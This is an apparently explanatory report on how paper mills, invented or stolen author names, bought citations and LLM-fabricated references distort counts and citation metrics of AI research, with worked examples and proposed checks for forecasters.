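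Even a small share of mill papers can have a large effect on growth in the total number of papers if that share rises quickly. In the example below, which uses invented starting numbers, genuine papers begin at 98,000 a year and grow by 5 percent annually. Mill papers begin at 2,000 a year and double every 18 months, the rate Richardson and colleagues found for suspected mill papers.

| | Start | After 3 years | After 6 years |
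|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine papers | 98,000 | 113,400 | 131,300 |
| Mill papers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 121,400 | 163,300 |
| Mill share | 2% | 7% | 20% |

The total grows by 63 percent in six years, while genuine research grows by 34 percent. The total's annual growth also rises from 6 percent in the first year to 12 percent in the sixth, although genuine research grows at the same rate throughout. A forecaster looking at the total could easily conclude that genuine research is accelerating.

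The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If mill papers double every three years instead, the total grows by 39 percent. An 18-month doubling also can't last long, since after twelve years the mills in this example would publish almost three times as many papers as everyone else.

Something similar happened in human-computer interaction. Zhou and colleagues report that the topic, as Web of Science defines it, grew from 1,022 papers in 2018 to 3,445 in 2022, or by 35.5 percent a year. Publishers have since retracted 5 of the 2018 papers and 1,626 of the 2022 papers. Without those, annual growth was about 15.6 percent, so retracted papers accounted for more than half of the apparent growth rate. Almost all of the topic's retractions involved fake peer review, though that doesn't prove that a mill wrote each paper.

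### Do mills reach the leading venues?

People often argue that mill papers appear mainly in marginal journals, so a forecaster can avoid them by counting only respectable ones. Mill papers do cluster. Richardson and colleagues tested 19,969 conferences run by the engineering association IEEE and found that only 84 had an abnormal number of retracted papers. Another test, which looked for tortured phrases (the strange synonyms produced when software rewords copied text), flagged 183 conferences.

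But a good ranking or a famous publisher doesn't keep mills out. In the 335-paper review, 88 percent of the retracted AI papers came from journals in the top two quartiles. Among the BuyTheBy advertisements that named a target, Elsevier, IEEE and Springer Nature appeared most often, although a mill may advertise one journal and publish in another. In cancer research, Scancar and colleagues' model flagged over 10 percent of the 2022 papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Some of those flags must be false, but the flagged share had risen steadily since the early 2000s.

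The most selective AI conferences are probably safer from paper mills. Mills sell quick and certain acceptance, which they can't easily guarantee at a conference that rejects most submissions, unless they control the reviewers. Growth figures suggest that mills did not drive most of the past decade's increase in AI papers. If they had, the AI Index total would probably have grown faster than the number of papers at leading conferences, but it grew far more slowly than the number at the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied.

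## Checking whether the authors exist and wrote the papers

A genuine paper can list a false author. This matters little when counting the world's papers, but counts of AI researchers, comparisons between countries and measures of output per person also depend on the names being correct.

### Four kinds of false authorship

Some listed authors don't exist. Others are real people who never agreed to be listed, who paid to be listed, or who were added as a courtesy, perhaps because they run the laboratory. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* points out that honorary authorship was unacceptable long before LLMs, even though nobody could reliably enforce the rule against it.

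Each kind distorts different figures. The table applies to databases that credit every listed author with a whole paper. A collaboration network is a map of who has written papers with whom.

| False author | Number of researchers | Output per author | Country and institution shares | Collaboration network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who doesn't exist | Too high | Too low or too high | Credit goes to whatever institution the uploader typed | Gains a false member |
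| Real person named without consent | Usually unaffected | Too high for that person | Too high for that person's employer and country | Gains false links |
| Buyer of a place | Too high if the buyer does no research | Too high for the buyer | Too high for the buyer's employer and country | Links strangers |
| Recipient of a courtesy place | Usually unaffected | Too high for the recipient | Changes only if the recipient works elsewhere | Exaggerates ties between colleagues |

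Invented coauthors can raise or lower the measured output per author. Suppose 100 researchers write 200 papers a year with two authors each, an average of 4 papers per researcher. If every paper adds a different invented coauthor, the database lists 300 researchers with an average of 2 papers each, so the workforce appears to triple and its productivity appears to halve. If each paper instead adds one of the same five invented names, the database lists 105 researchers with an average of 5.7 papers each.

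### The names that LLMs invent

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, looked for authors who don't exist by first asking LLMs to invent some. They sent sets of 30 prompts to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One set asked for a single fictional expert, such as an AI researcher, and another asked for two people who work together, such as coauthors. They counted the names in the answers.

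| Model family | Favourite name | Highest share of single-expert answers | Usual partner | Highest share of pair answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini (Google) | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Elara Voss | 23% | None | |

Brzozowski and Chung say that the pairs appear together far more often than chance would predict. Their Claude figures support a weaker claim. In the Claude version with the 23 percent rate, Vasquez appeared in 60 percent of the pair answers and Chen in 30 percent, so they would have appeared together in 18 percent if chosen independently. Across all nine Claude versions, they appeared together in 26 of 270 answers, about twice as many as independent choices would give.

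The researchers next searched for the names on ResearchGate, a site where scientists post their papers, and kept 436 publication records after checking the results by hand. They also counted the pages each month that contained pairs of the surnames LLMs generate most often, and the pages that contained pairs of similar surnames LLMs generate less often, such as Ramirez and Weber. The count for the less common LLM choices stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The count for the most common choices rose from December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. Part of that gap may come from the search method, because the researchers collected up to 30 results per query for the most common choices and only 10 for the others.

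### The Zenodo records

Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can upload a document there and get a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented authors, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title had an entry in Crossref. Both have websites, but the sites list DOIs that don't resolve and an ISSN (a journal's registration number) that belongs to a real Chinese journal.

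The search returned 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were attributed to the two journals, and most had publication dates between 2020 and 2023.

The person who uploads a document to Zenodo types in its publication date and can enter any year. The DOI has a separate date. DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, stamps each one with the time of registration, and the uploader can't alter that stamp. For 99 percent of the records the stamps fell in March or April 2026. Zenodo had received one or two such papers a month through 2025, then 991 in March and 666 in April. (The two months add up to slightly more than 1,655, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

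Researchers often upload their own older papers, so a late stamp doesn't prove fraud by itself. But a real paper already published in a journal normally has a DOI from its publisher, and the uploader links to it. The six real papers had those links, and none of the 1,655 did.

As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the fakes. Any database that imports DataCite's records could still include them, so a forecaster should search such a database for the two journal titles before using its computing or materials counts.

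### How false dates damage earlier years

Backdated fake papers can distort the counts for past years, which forecasters tend to treat as settled. Suppose a small topic had 1,000 papers in 2022, 1,200 in 2023 and 1,440 in 2024, growing 20 percent a year. In 2026 somebody uploads 400 fakes dated 2022. The database now shows 1,400 papers for 2022, so the topic appears to shrink by 14 percent in 2023 and to grow by only 3 percent from 2022 to 2024. The 2026 count doesn't change, so a forecaster who looks there for a flood of fakes won't find these.

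False dates can also distort estimates of how much text is AI-written, because these estimates use papers from before ChatGPT as samples of human writing. In the earlier single-word example, the estimated LLM share was (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 20 percent. If backdated LLM text makes up 5 percent of the supposedly human sample, the word's frequency in that sample rises from 10 to 11 percent and the estimate falls to (14 − 11) / (30 − 11), or about 16 percent.

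The 1,655 records are far too few to distort the counts for AI as a whole, but they could distort the counts for a narrow topic. The easiest protection is to keep a dated copy of every download. If the 2027 copy has many more papers for 2022 than the 2025 copy did, the forecaster can check the papers added in between, though some will be genuine papers that were added late.

### What a search by name misses

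Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in the Zenodo set, even though the researchers hadn't searched for her there, but she was listed on only 77 of the 1,655 papers, or under 5 percent. The next most frequent, Liam Chen with 74 papers and Sofia Jensen with 48, were not among the names the models produced most often. A forecaster who searched only for those names would have missed most of these records. Such a search also can't find a fake paper whose maker chose an ordinary name.

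The most common names also change between model versions. Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6 percent of those from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski told Maiberg that tracing a name to a particular model may soon stop working, because text containing these names is now entering the training data of every developer's models.

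Real people have these names too. Brzozowski and Chung counted an author as invented only when they could find nobody of that name in the stated field at the stated institution, and they concede that some of the people they counted may be real. A filter that used names alone would disproportionately exclude real researchers called Vasquez, Chen or Okafor, and so would bias the country comparisons it was meant to correct.

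One of the researchers' own examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether an author exists. A ResearchGate profile under the name Mei-Lin Zhang, at Covenant University in Nigeria, listed 35 papers by May 2026 on subjects from oil refineries to radiographic imaging. None had been cited, and several had coauthors with names that LLMs often generate. The researchers describe this as a synthetic research group. But ResearchGate had verified the profile through a university email address, so a real person may be behind it, with or without real coauthors.

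### Papers under famous names

One reason to put a real researcher's name on a fake paper is that an invented author has no reputation. Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (November 2026) exposed a group of little-known journals that did this with the names of AI researchers. Google Scholar had notified Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, about a paper under his name that he hadn't written. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which told him the article was gone. But the paper was still online under another person's name, and two days later it had a third author.

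Said found two more journals with the same editor-in-chief and board, one of which had published dozens of papers under the names of prominent academics. Asaf's (2026) report lists Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, and shows a paper that lists several famous researchers together. Another Stanford professor, Jure Leskovec, said he had not written the paper under his name or known it existed. All three journals' web addresses dated from 2026, but their sites displayed papers from several years earlier, so the papers' dates may be false as well as their authors.

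The likely purpose is advertising. All three journals charge authors to publish, and Said worries that a new doctoral student who sees his name there will think it is safe to submit. Manning had already seen two fakes under his name in other journals, and he asked Google Scholar above all not to index them.

The number of fake papers is small so far. NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) described another network with more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under real professors' names. A hundred papers would add 0.04 percent to a year's AI total, but fakes could still distort a single university's count. Forty would add almost 5 percent to the 878 generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues counted for Carnegie Mellon.

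A very famous name may even make a fake paper easier to spot. *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026) describes a fake paper under the name of Eric Topol, a cardiologist with over a million social media followers. The paper, its journal and its publisher all disappeared within hours of Topol's complaint. A professor with a smaller audience might not hear of a fake for months.

### Places for sale and improbable output

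Journals that steal names also give paying authors a place to publish. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis discovered a fake paper under his own name and downloaded all 220 articles from the journal that published it. In *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025), he reports that the first five articles all carried the names of academics at well-known universities who had almost certainly not submitted them. Two other scholars listed as authors in the journal had been dead for years. The stolen names stopped after the first 52 articles, when the journal had what looked like a publication record to show customers. Papers with stolen names made up no more than 24 percent of the journal, according to Spinellis's data, although Dominy calls them the predominant group.

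The later articles mostly had working contact addresses. One author told Spinellis that the editors may publish a ready-made article first and then invite someone to appear as its corresponding author. The journal charged $500, less than the $788 median for a first-author place in the BuyTheBy advertisements. In such a scheme the name on a paper can change after publication, as it did on Said's, so a count of papers by country may depend on when a forecaster downloads the records.

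If people are buying or generating papers, some of them should be publishing implausibly often. For AI the evidence is indirect. For example, Lin and colleagues found a rise in authors who post several surveys a month. In biomedicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that two names recurred on 11 papers in one journal in a year. The papers covered unrelated fields and contained 15 invented references. Neither finding shows what share of AI papers come from such authors.

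High output is also weak evidence against any one person. The head of a laboratory with 15 students who each write four papers a year may appear on all 60. If each paper has six authors and the forecaster divides the credit equally, the laboratory head gets credit for 10, which is less alarming. A threshold low enough to flag the Mei-Lin Zhang profile, whose 35 papers came out at about one a month, would also flag many people like the laboratory head.

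### Five checks on an author

No single check detects both invented people and stolen names, so a forecaster needs several. The table lists them in the order to apply them to a suspicious paper.

| Check | Cost | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifiers | One automatic query per record | People who never registered, and small journals without DOIs |
| Institutional email | Minutes per author, plus the wait for a reply | Independent researchers, people who have changed jobs, and staff who use private addresses |
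| Earlier record | Seconds, or longer for a common name | Newcomers and people who have changed their names |
| Coherence of topics | Several minutes of reading | Statisticians, AI specialists who work with many fields, and heads of large laboratories |
| Registration date against stated date | One automatic query per record | People who upload their own old papers, and journals that register back issues late |

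The usual identifier for researchers is an ORCID, a code they register themselves. It helps distinguish two people with the same name, but it doesn't prove that either exists. Spinellis proposes that ORCID confirm each person's identity and that only a code's owner be able to attach papers to it. Dominy describes a separate registry of verified scientists, opensci.id, whose promoter works for the company that published Dominy's article. A working DOI is weak evidence that a paper is genuine, since both the Zenodo fakes and Spinellis's had one. It is more useful to check whether the ISSN given for the journal belongs to a journal with that title.

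An email address on the paper is even weaker evidence. More than half of the 220 contact addresses that Spinellis collected were Gmail accounts. He gives details of four articles that he judged human-written, and all four had Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook addresses, while several of the fakes had addresses at American universities. A filter that accepted only university addresses would have kept those fakes and rejected the four he judged human-written. The check works better if the forecaster finds the person's address on the university's own website and asks whether they wrote the paper, because an address on the paper may be made up. Retraction Watch's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes fake preprints on the server SSRN that listed nonexistent authors at real universities. The first authors mostly gave Outlook addresses or made-up institutional ones.

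A record of earlier papers is good evidence that a person exists, but not that they wrote the paper, because a fake paper can use the name of an established researcher such as Hinton. Requiring such a record could also distort a growth estimate more than any other check. Newcomers account for much of the recent growth in mathematics papers on arXiv, and a forecaster who excluded everyone without earlier papers would remove that growth whether or not the papers were genuine.

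A paper's topic can sometimes reveal that someone's name was stolen. Manning studies language, so a paper under his name in a journal of clinical medicine looks wrong. But the paper attributed to Said was close enough to his real work to seem plausible. Comparing the registration date with the stated date exposes backdating whoever the named author is, but it can't detect a fake with an accurate date.

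A paper that fails a check should get a closer look rather than be removed automatically. If the closer look shows that one of five authors bought a place on a real study, the forecaster should remove that author from the country and researcher figures but keep the paper. If none of the listed authors wrote the paper, the forecaster usually has to remove the paper too.

For a large database, the slower checks are practical only on a random sample. If a forecaster checks 300 papers and finds 6 with false authors, the best estimate is that 2 percent of papers in the database have false authors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 percent. These checks will miss most courtesy authors, because they exist, answer their email and work in the right field.

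## Checking whether the citations are real and freely given

A paper by real authors can still contain references that somebody paid for, or references to works that don't exist. Citation counts are useful because a citation is supposed to mean that a researcher found an earlier work worth mentioning. It means that only if the earlier work exists and the researcher freely chose to cite it.

### How people arrange citations

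The simplest way to inflate a citation count is to buy citations. Paper mills increasingly sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a post from ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers. LLMs may be pushing mills into this business, because authors who can generate a manuscript themselves no longer need to pay for one.

In an exchange ring, or citation cartel, members cite one another's papers whether or not they are relevant. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* gives the example of the journal *Advances in Difference Equations*, where citation data revealed a strong cartel. Springer Nature tried several times to reform the journal and then closed it. Paper mills also have their papers cite one another. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers, over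 90 percent of them from three Chinese mills. These papers cited one another at a rate above 40 percent. Removing mill papers from a database therefore also removes some of the citations that made other mill papers look influential.

Editors and peer reviewers can demand citations because authors need their approval. *The dangers of using bibliometrics with polluted data* (deevybee, 2025), a blog post by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, describes a "review mill" of Italian medical researchers who used their position as reviewers to make authors cite the group's work. Bishop and two colleagues identified the group by the generic templates in its reviews, but outsiders can read reviews only in the few journals that publish them. The most prolific member had almost 3,000 reviews recorded on Web of Science, and Bishop's team could read only a handful.

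Someone can also add citations without changing the paper. Publishers can send Crossref a reference list along with a paper's record, and a database may count citations from that list instead of the PDF. "Sneaked" references are in the record but not in the paper. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which at least 9 percent of references were sneaked in and 56 percent had gone missing from citation databases. The databases probably undercounted citations overall, but they still credited some researchers with citations that no paper contained.

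| Arrangement | What it looks like in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A few papers each cite one author many times, often with identical lists | One group dominates a narrow topic |
| Exchange ring | A group's papers send an unusual share of their references to one another | Few other people work in the specialty |
| Pressure from an editor or reviewer | References to one journal or group appear between the preprint and the published version | The reviewer pointed out relevant work |
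| Sneaked references | The database lists references that the PDF doesn't contain | The software misread the list |
| Heavy self-citation | Much of an author's count comes from their own papers | The author has worked on one problem for decades |

Reviewer pressure is easier to check for in AI than in most fields because AI researchers usually post a preprint before peer review. A forecaster can compare the preprint's reference list with the published version's.

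### Buying 50 citations for an invented scholar

In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) at New York University Abu Dhabi tested whether anyone could buy citations. They first surveyed faculty at ten leading universities. Most respondents said they considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60 percent of those got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so these figures are rough.

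The team then invented a researcher interested in fake news, at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers under his name that cited only one another. arXiv required an institutional email address or an endorsement, and the researcher had neither. Three other sites, ResearchGate, Authorea and OSF, accepted the papers. Google Scholar soon gave him 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked him 36th among scholars of fake news. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce exactly those two numbers, though some of the citations went to papers that the team listed as references but never wrote.

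All of those citations were self-citations. To get some from other people, the team contacted a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" service. The seller charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team bought 50 and listed ten of the fake papers to be cited. Four papers citing them appeared within 33 days, and a fifth completed the order after 40 days.

Four of the five citing papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five didn't mention any work from their reference lists in the main text. The seller also seemed to be filling several orders at once, since one other author received the same 18 citations from all five papers. When the team checked everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023, they found 11 authors with suspicious blocks of citations.

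One purchase shows that citations are for sale, but not how many people buy them. It also shows that Google Scholar does little to stop buyers. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had already used false papers to demonstrate this weakness in *The Google Scholar Experiment*. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) complained that the platform had still taken no visible action, almost a year after a cat named Larry became its most highly cited cat. Authorea took down the invented researcher's papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept their citations.

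### Telling bought citations from popular work

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for real people with suspicious counts. They searched 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year, and kept 114 who had received 18 or more citations from a single paper. They then compared five of the worst cases with authors of similar age, field and output.

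In their peak year, 96 percent of the five suspicious authors' Google Scholar citations were missing from Scopus, compared with 43 percent for similar authors. Some papers cited one of the five 45 times, while no paper cited any of the similar authors more than 15 times. The five also had sudden spikes in citations, but this isn't additional evidence, because the researchers selected them for those spikes.

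A citation spike is especially weak evidence of manipulation in AI, where a useful method can go from unknown to standard within a year. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* argues that, across science, a very fast rise in citations may mean that a scientist is committing fraud or is one of the best.

The number of citations per citing paper is more informative. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index, or c²-index, similar to the h-index. A scientist's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite their work at least n times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations in one large database, 99 percent had an index of 12 or less, while the five suspicious authors had between 23 and 45.

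Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, because later papers cite many of their works together. But those papers account for only a small share of a laureate's citations, so the researchers multiply the index by that share. After this adjustment, no laureate scores above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all score above 5.

The c²-index would miss a small purchase of citations. The team's 50 bought citations came from only five papers, so on their own they would give an index of 5, well within the normal range. A seller can also hide a larger purchase by spreading it over more papers.

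A suspicious citation pattern doesn't show who arranged it, but a forecaster can drop the citations without knowing. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that seem designed to raise citation counts. The researchers who gained most from them denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles to publishers themselves.

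### Clarivate's exclusions

Clarivate selects candidates for its annual list of Highly Cited Researchers by their citations, then removes those whose records raise concerns about integrity. The 2021 figures and the 2024 percentage below come from Clarivate, and the other figures come from Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*.

| List | Candidates excluded |
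|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 (4.5%) |
| 2022 | about 500 |
| 2023 | about 1,000 |
| 2024 | over 2,000 (23%) |
| 2025 | about 2,400 |

Judging by the percentages, the number of candidates grew by about 30 percent between 2021 and 2024, while exclusions rose almost sevenfold. Part of the rise comes from stricter checking. Clarivate started using Retraction Watch's database in 2022, and in 2025 it applied its rules on self-citation, retractions and very high output more thoroughly. Some of those rules have little to do with bought citations. In 2025, for example, it excluded 432 people for publishing implausibly often. So the table can't show how fast citation fraud is growing, but it shows that by 2024 Clarivate didn't trust the records of nearly a quarter of the people who qualified on citations alone.

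The latest list, published on November 18, 2026, has 6,802 people. Clarivate's Q&A page, *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), describes the screening but doesn't give the number of people excluded. Pendlebury (2026), in *2026 Analysis*, lists filters for very high output, excessive self-citation and unusual patterns of publication and citation. Clarivate keeps the thresholds secret so that nobody can aim just below them, which also means that a forecaster can't apply the same filters to other data. The exclusions change who is on the list but not the citation counts in Web of Science.

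### What mathematics adds

Clarivate restored mathematics to its list of highly cited researchers in 2025, two years after dropping it. Its analysts now screen the field's most-cited papers before choosing researchers, because even a modest network of colleagues who cite one another can displace more influential work. Suppose a mathematics paper needs 20 citations to be among the most cited of its year. Fifteen colleagues who each cite a paper once could raise it from 5 citations to that cutoff. In a field where the cutoff is 500, those 15 citations would make almost no difference.

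*Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* compares self-citation among the 89 mathematicians on Clarivate's 2019 list and the thousand most-cited authors in the database *Mathematical Reviews*. A typical mathematician on the list received 12.9 percent of their citations from their own papers, against 6.9 percent for the other group. Their own work also made up 15.6 percent of the references in their papers, against 7.0 percent for the other group. Seven of the 89 had papers retracted, mostly for plagiarism, duplication or suspected use of a paper mill.

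The comparison with winners of major prizes is harder to believe. Prizewinners cited their own work in 7.9 percent of their references, yet self-citations made up only 0.22 percent of the citations they received. At the first rate, a mathematician who wrote 50 papers with 30 references each would cite their own work about 119 times. They would need roughly 54,000 citations for those 119 to be 0.22 percent of the total. Few mathematicians have close to that many, so the 0.22 percent may be an error or may have been calculated differently. The gap between Clarivate's list and the thousand most-cited authors doesn't depend on this figure.

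### Counting invented references

When an LLM writes a reference, it can produce a plausible title and author list for a paper that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hallucinated references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

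Their software extracted the title from each reference, searched for it in records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. They then used an LLM to set aside references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54 percent that remained unmatched.

A reference that still had no match could be real. It might be to an obscure book, or the software might have garbled the title. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the increase as invented. For instance, if the share was 0.2 percent before LLMs and is 0.5 percent now, they would estimate that 0.3 percent of references are invented.

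| Collection | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That figure is less exact than it looks because the last four months are a projection. It also reflects medicine more than AI, since PubMed Central accounted for 64 percent of the August total and arXiv for 26 percent.

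The estimate would be too high if ordinary matching errors had also increased, perhaps because authors now cite more sources that databases don't cover. But the rate was higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing, which supports the researchers' explanation. Zhao and colleagues think their figure is more likely too low. They accepted approximate titles, and they counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference that other authors copy can pass as real.

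Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) got a similar result with far fewer papers and much more checking by hand. Their paper, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, covers every paper from four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no untraceable references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of that year's 353 papers. At 30 references per paper, that would be 0.36 percent of references, close to the arXiv rate, although some of the 38 were real works with reworded titles. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found invented references in AI research too, in nearly 300 papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

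Nobody knows whether the share of papers with fabricated references is still rising. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and failed, though it still got authors and DOIs wrong. They expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve. But ALPSP reports that one in 277 papers had a fabricated reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025. Both could be right, because papers published in early 2026 may have been written many months earlier with older models.

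### What moderation and peer review catch

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8 percent of invented references still got past moderation. These figures imply that the rejected manuscripts held about 6 percent of all submitted references and 21 percent of the invented ones. That is a good result given that moderators don't systematically check reference lists.

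Journals don't catch many invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

Removing every paper with an invented reference from a count of research could discard real work, because a team can run a real experiment and then let an LLM fill in the background section. Most affected papers have only a few invented references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Removing affected papers would also hide some of the people entering the field. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers.

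### Credit for people who are already famous

The names in an invented reference are often made up. When they match real researchers, those researchers have on average 69 percent more papers and 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable real references.

Much of this credit never reaches them, because OpenAlex normally ignores references it can't match to a work. Google Scholar counts more of these references. It credited the invented scholar from Abu Dhabi with citations to papers nobody had written, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of its entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

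LLMs may shift far more credit by suggesting real papers than by inventing references. Zhao and colleagues examined the valid references in papers that contained invented ones. These valid references also favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with references in papers from the same month and subfield with reference lists of the same length. The researchers suspect that LLMs recommended many of them.

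They call this evidence suggestive, but inexperience could also explain it. Affected papers tend to have less experienced authors, and a newcomer may know only the famous work in a field, with or without an LLM. The comparison didn't match papers on their authors' experience, so it can't rule this out. An experiment in which researchers wrote the same background section with and without an LLM would be a better test.

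If LLMs do favour famous papers, they change who gets citations without changing the total. Suppose the most-cited 1 percent of papers receive 15 percent of the references that people choose and 30 percent of those that LLMs choose. Once LLMs choose a third of all references, the top papers' share rises from 15 to 20 percent. A forecaster could mistake this increase for evidence that a few breakthroughs had become more important, or that the field had grown too crowded for new ideas, as Chu and Evans argue happens in large fields.

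### More papers mean more citations

Growth in the number of papers adds much more to citation totals than invented references do. The arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues studied had about 30 references each. Between September 2024 and September 2026, monthly submissions rose from 20,569 to 40,363. At 30 references per paper, the increase adds about 594,000 references a month. At the 0.39 percent rate, about 4,700 of the references in September 2026 would be invented.

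The extra references outnumber the invented ones by more than 120 to one. The rate of invented references may have risen since August 2025, but even a rate ten times as high would produce about 47,000 of them, less than a twelfth of the increase in references. These figures cover all of arXiv. The cs.AI category also roughly doubled in those two years, so its papers together probably contain about twice as many citations as before.

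Citation counts can rise just because more papers are being published, which is called citation inflation. If one in every thousand new arXiv papers cites a particular work, that work receives about 21 citations from the September 2024 papers and 40 from the September 2026 papers. Its monthly citations almost double even though its standing hasn't changed. A forecaster who sees AI papers collecting citations faster than they used to may only be seeing this inflation.

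Misused references are also more common than invented ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical papers, which estimated that 11.9 percent of references had a major error, meaning that the source didn't support the citing author's claim. That estimate predates LLMs. If the share has stayed constant, it doesn't affect citation growth, but it does mean that a real, freely chosen citation doesn't always show that the author read the work.

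Bought citations are a tiny part of the total, but they can greatly improve one person's record. An author with 20 papers, each cited ten times, has an h-index of 10. Eight more citations to each of 18 of those papers would raise the h-index to 18, the level Hirsch suggested for a full professor. That takes 144 citations, and the seller in the Abu Dhabi study would have charged $800 for 150.

A few hundred extra citations can also distort a journal's impact factor. Suppose a journal published 100 papers in the past two years, and other papers cited them 200 times this year. Its impact factor is 2, and another 300 citations would raise it to 5. Those 300 would be 0.05 percent of the extra references that arXiv's growth adds in a month.

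### Remedies

The table applies five corrections to citation inflation and to the invented scholar's two sets of citations.

| Correction | Number of papers doubles | 50 bought citations | 380 self-citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and year normalisation | Mostly corrects for it | Keeps all 50 | Keeps all 380 |
| Percentile ranks | Mostly corrects for it | Keeps all 50 | Keeps all 380 |
| Removing self-citations | No correction | Keeps all 50 | Removes all 380 |
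| Counting each citing paper once per author | No correction | Reduces them to 5 | Reduces them to 20 |
| Counting only citations from checked sources | Corrects only for growth outside those sources | Keeps those from approved journals | Removes all 380 |

**Field and year normalisation** divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A 2020 paper with 40 citations scores 2.0 if the average is 20, and so does a 2024 paper with 60 citations if the average is 30. According to HKU's *Evolving Benchmarks*, Clarivate makes a related adjustment for researchers who work across several fields by adapting the threshold for a highly cited paper to each field.

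This is the best way to correct for inflation when comparing countries or laboratories. It can't show whether AI research as a whole is advancing faster, because the average score is 1.0 every year by definition. Fake papers can also distort it. If 1,000 genuine papers average 20 citations and someone adds 250 fakes that nobody cites, the average falls to 16, and a genuine paper with 40 citations scores 2.5 instead of 2.0. Analysts should therefore remove fakes from the paper count before calculating scores.

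**Percentile ranks** measure how many of a country's papers are among, say, the most-cited 1 percent of their year. They limit the influence of a single huge success, since a paper already in the top group gains nothing from more citations. But buying citations for papers just below the cutoff can change the result a lot. If the cutoff is 60 citations, buying 50 could lift three papers with 45 each into the top group.

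Fake papers also distort this measure. Adding 20,000 uncited fakes to 200,000 genuine papers expands the top 1 percent from 2,000 places to 2,200, and genuine papers fill the extra 200. A fixed-length list, such as the AI Index's top hundred, avoids this problem.

**Removing self-citations** is easy when a database identifies authors reliably. The self-citation rate is also somewhat informative. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) found that highly cited scientists with a retracted paper cited themselves more than those without one. But removing self-citations doesn't remove purchased citations, because the buyer isn't an author of the citing papers. It also misses exchange rings whose members avoid writing papers together.

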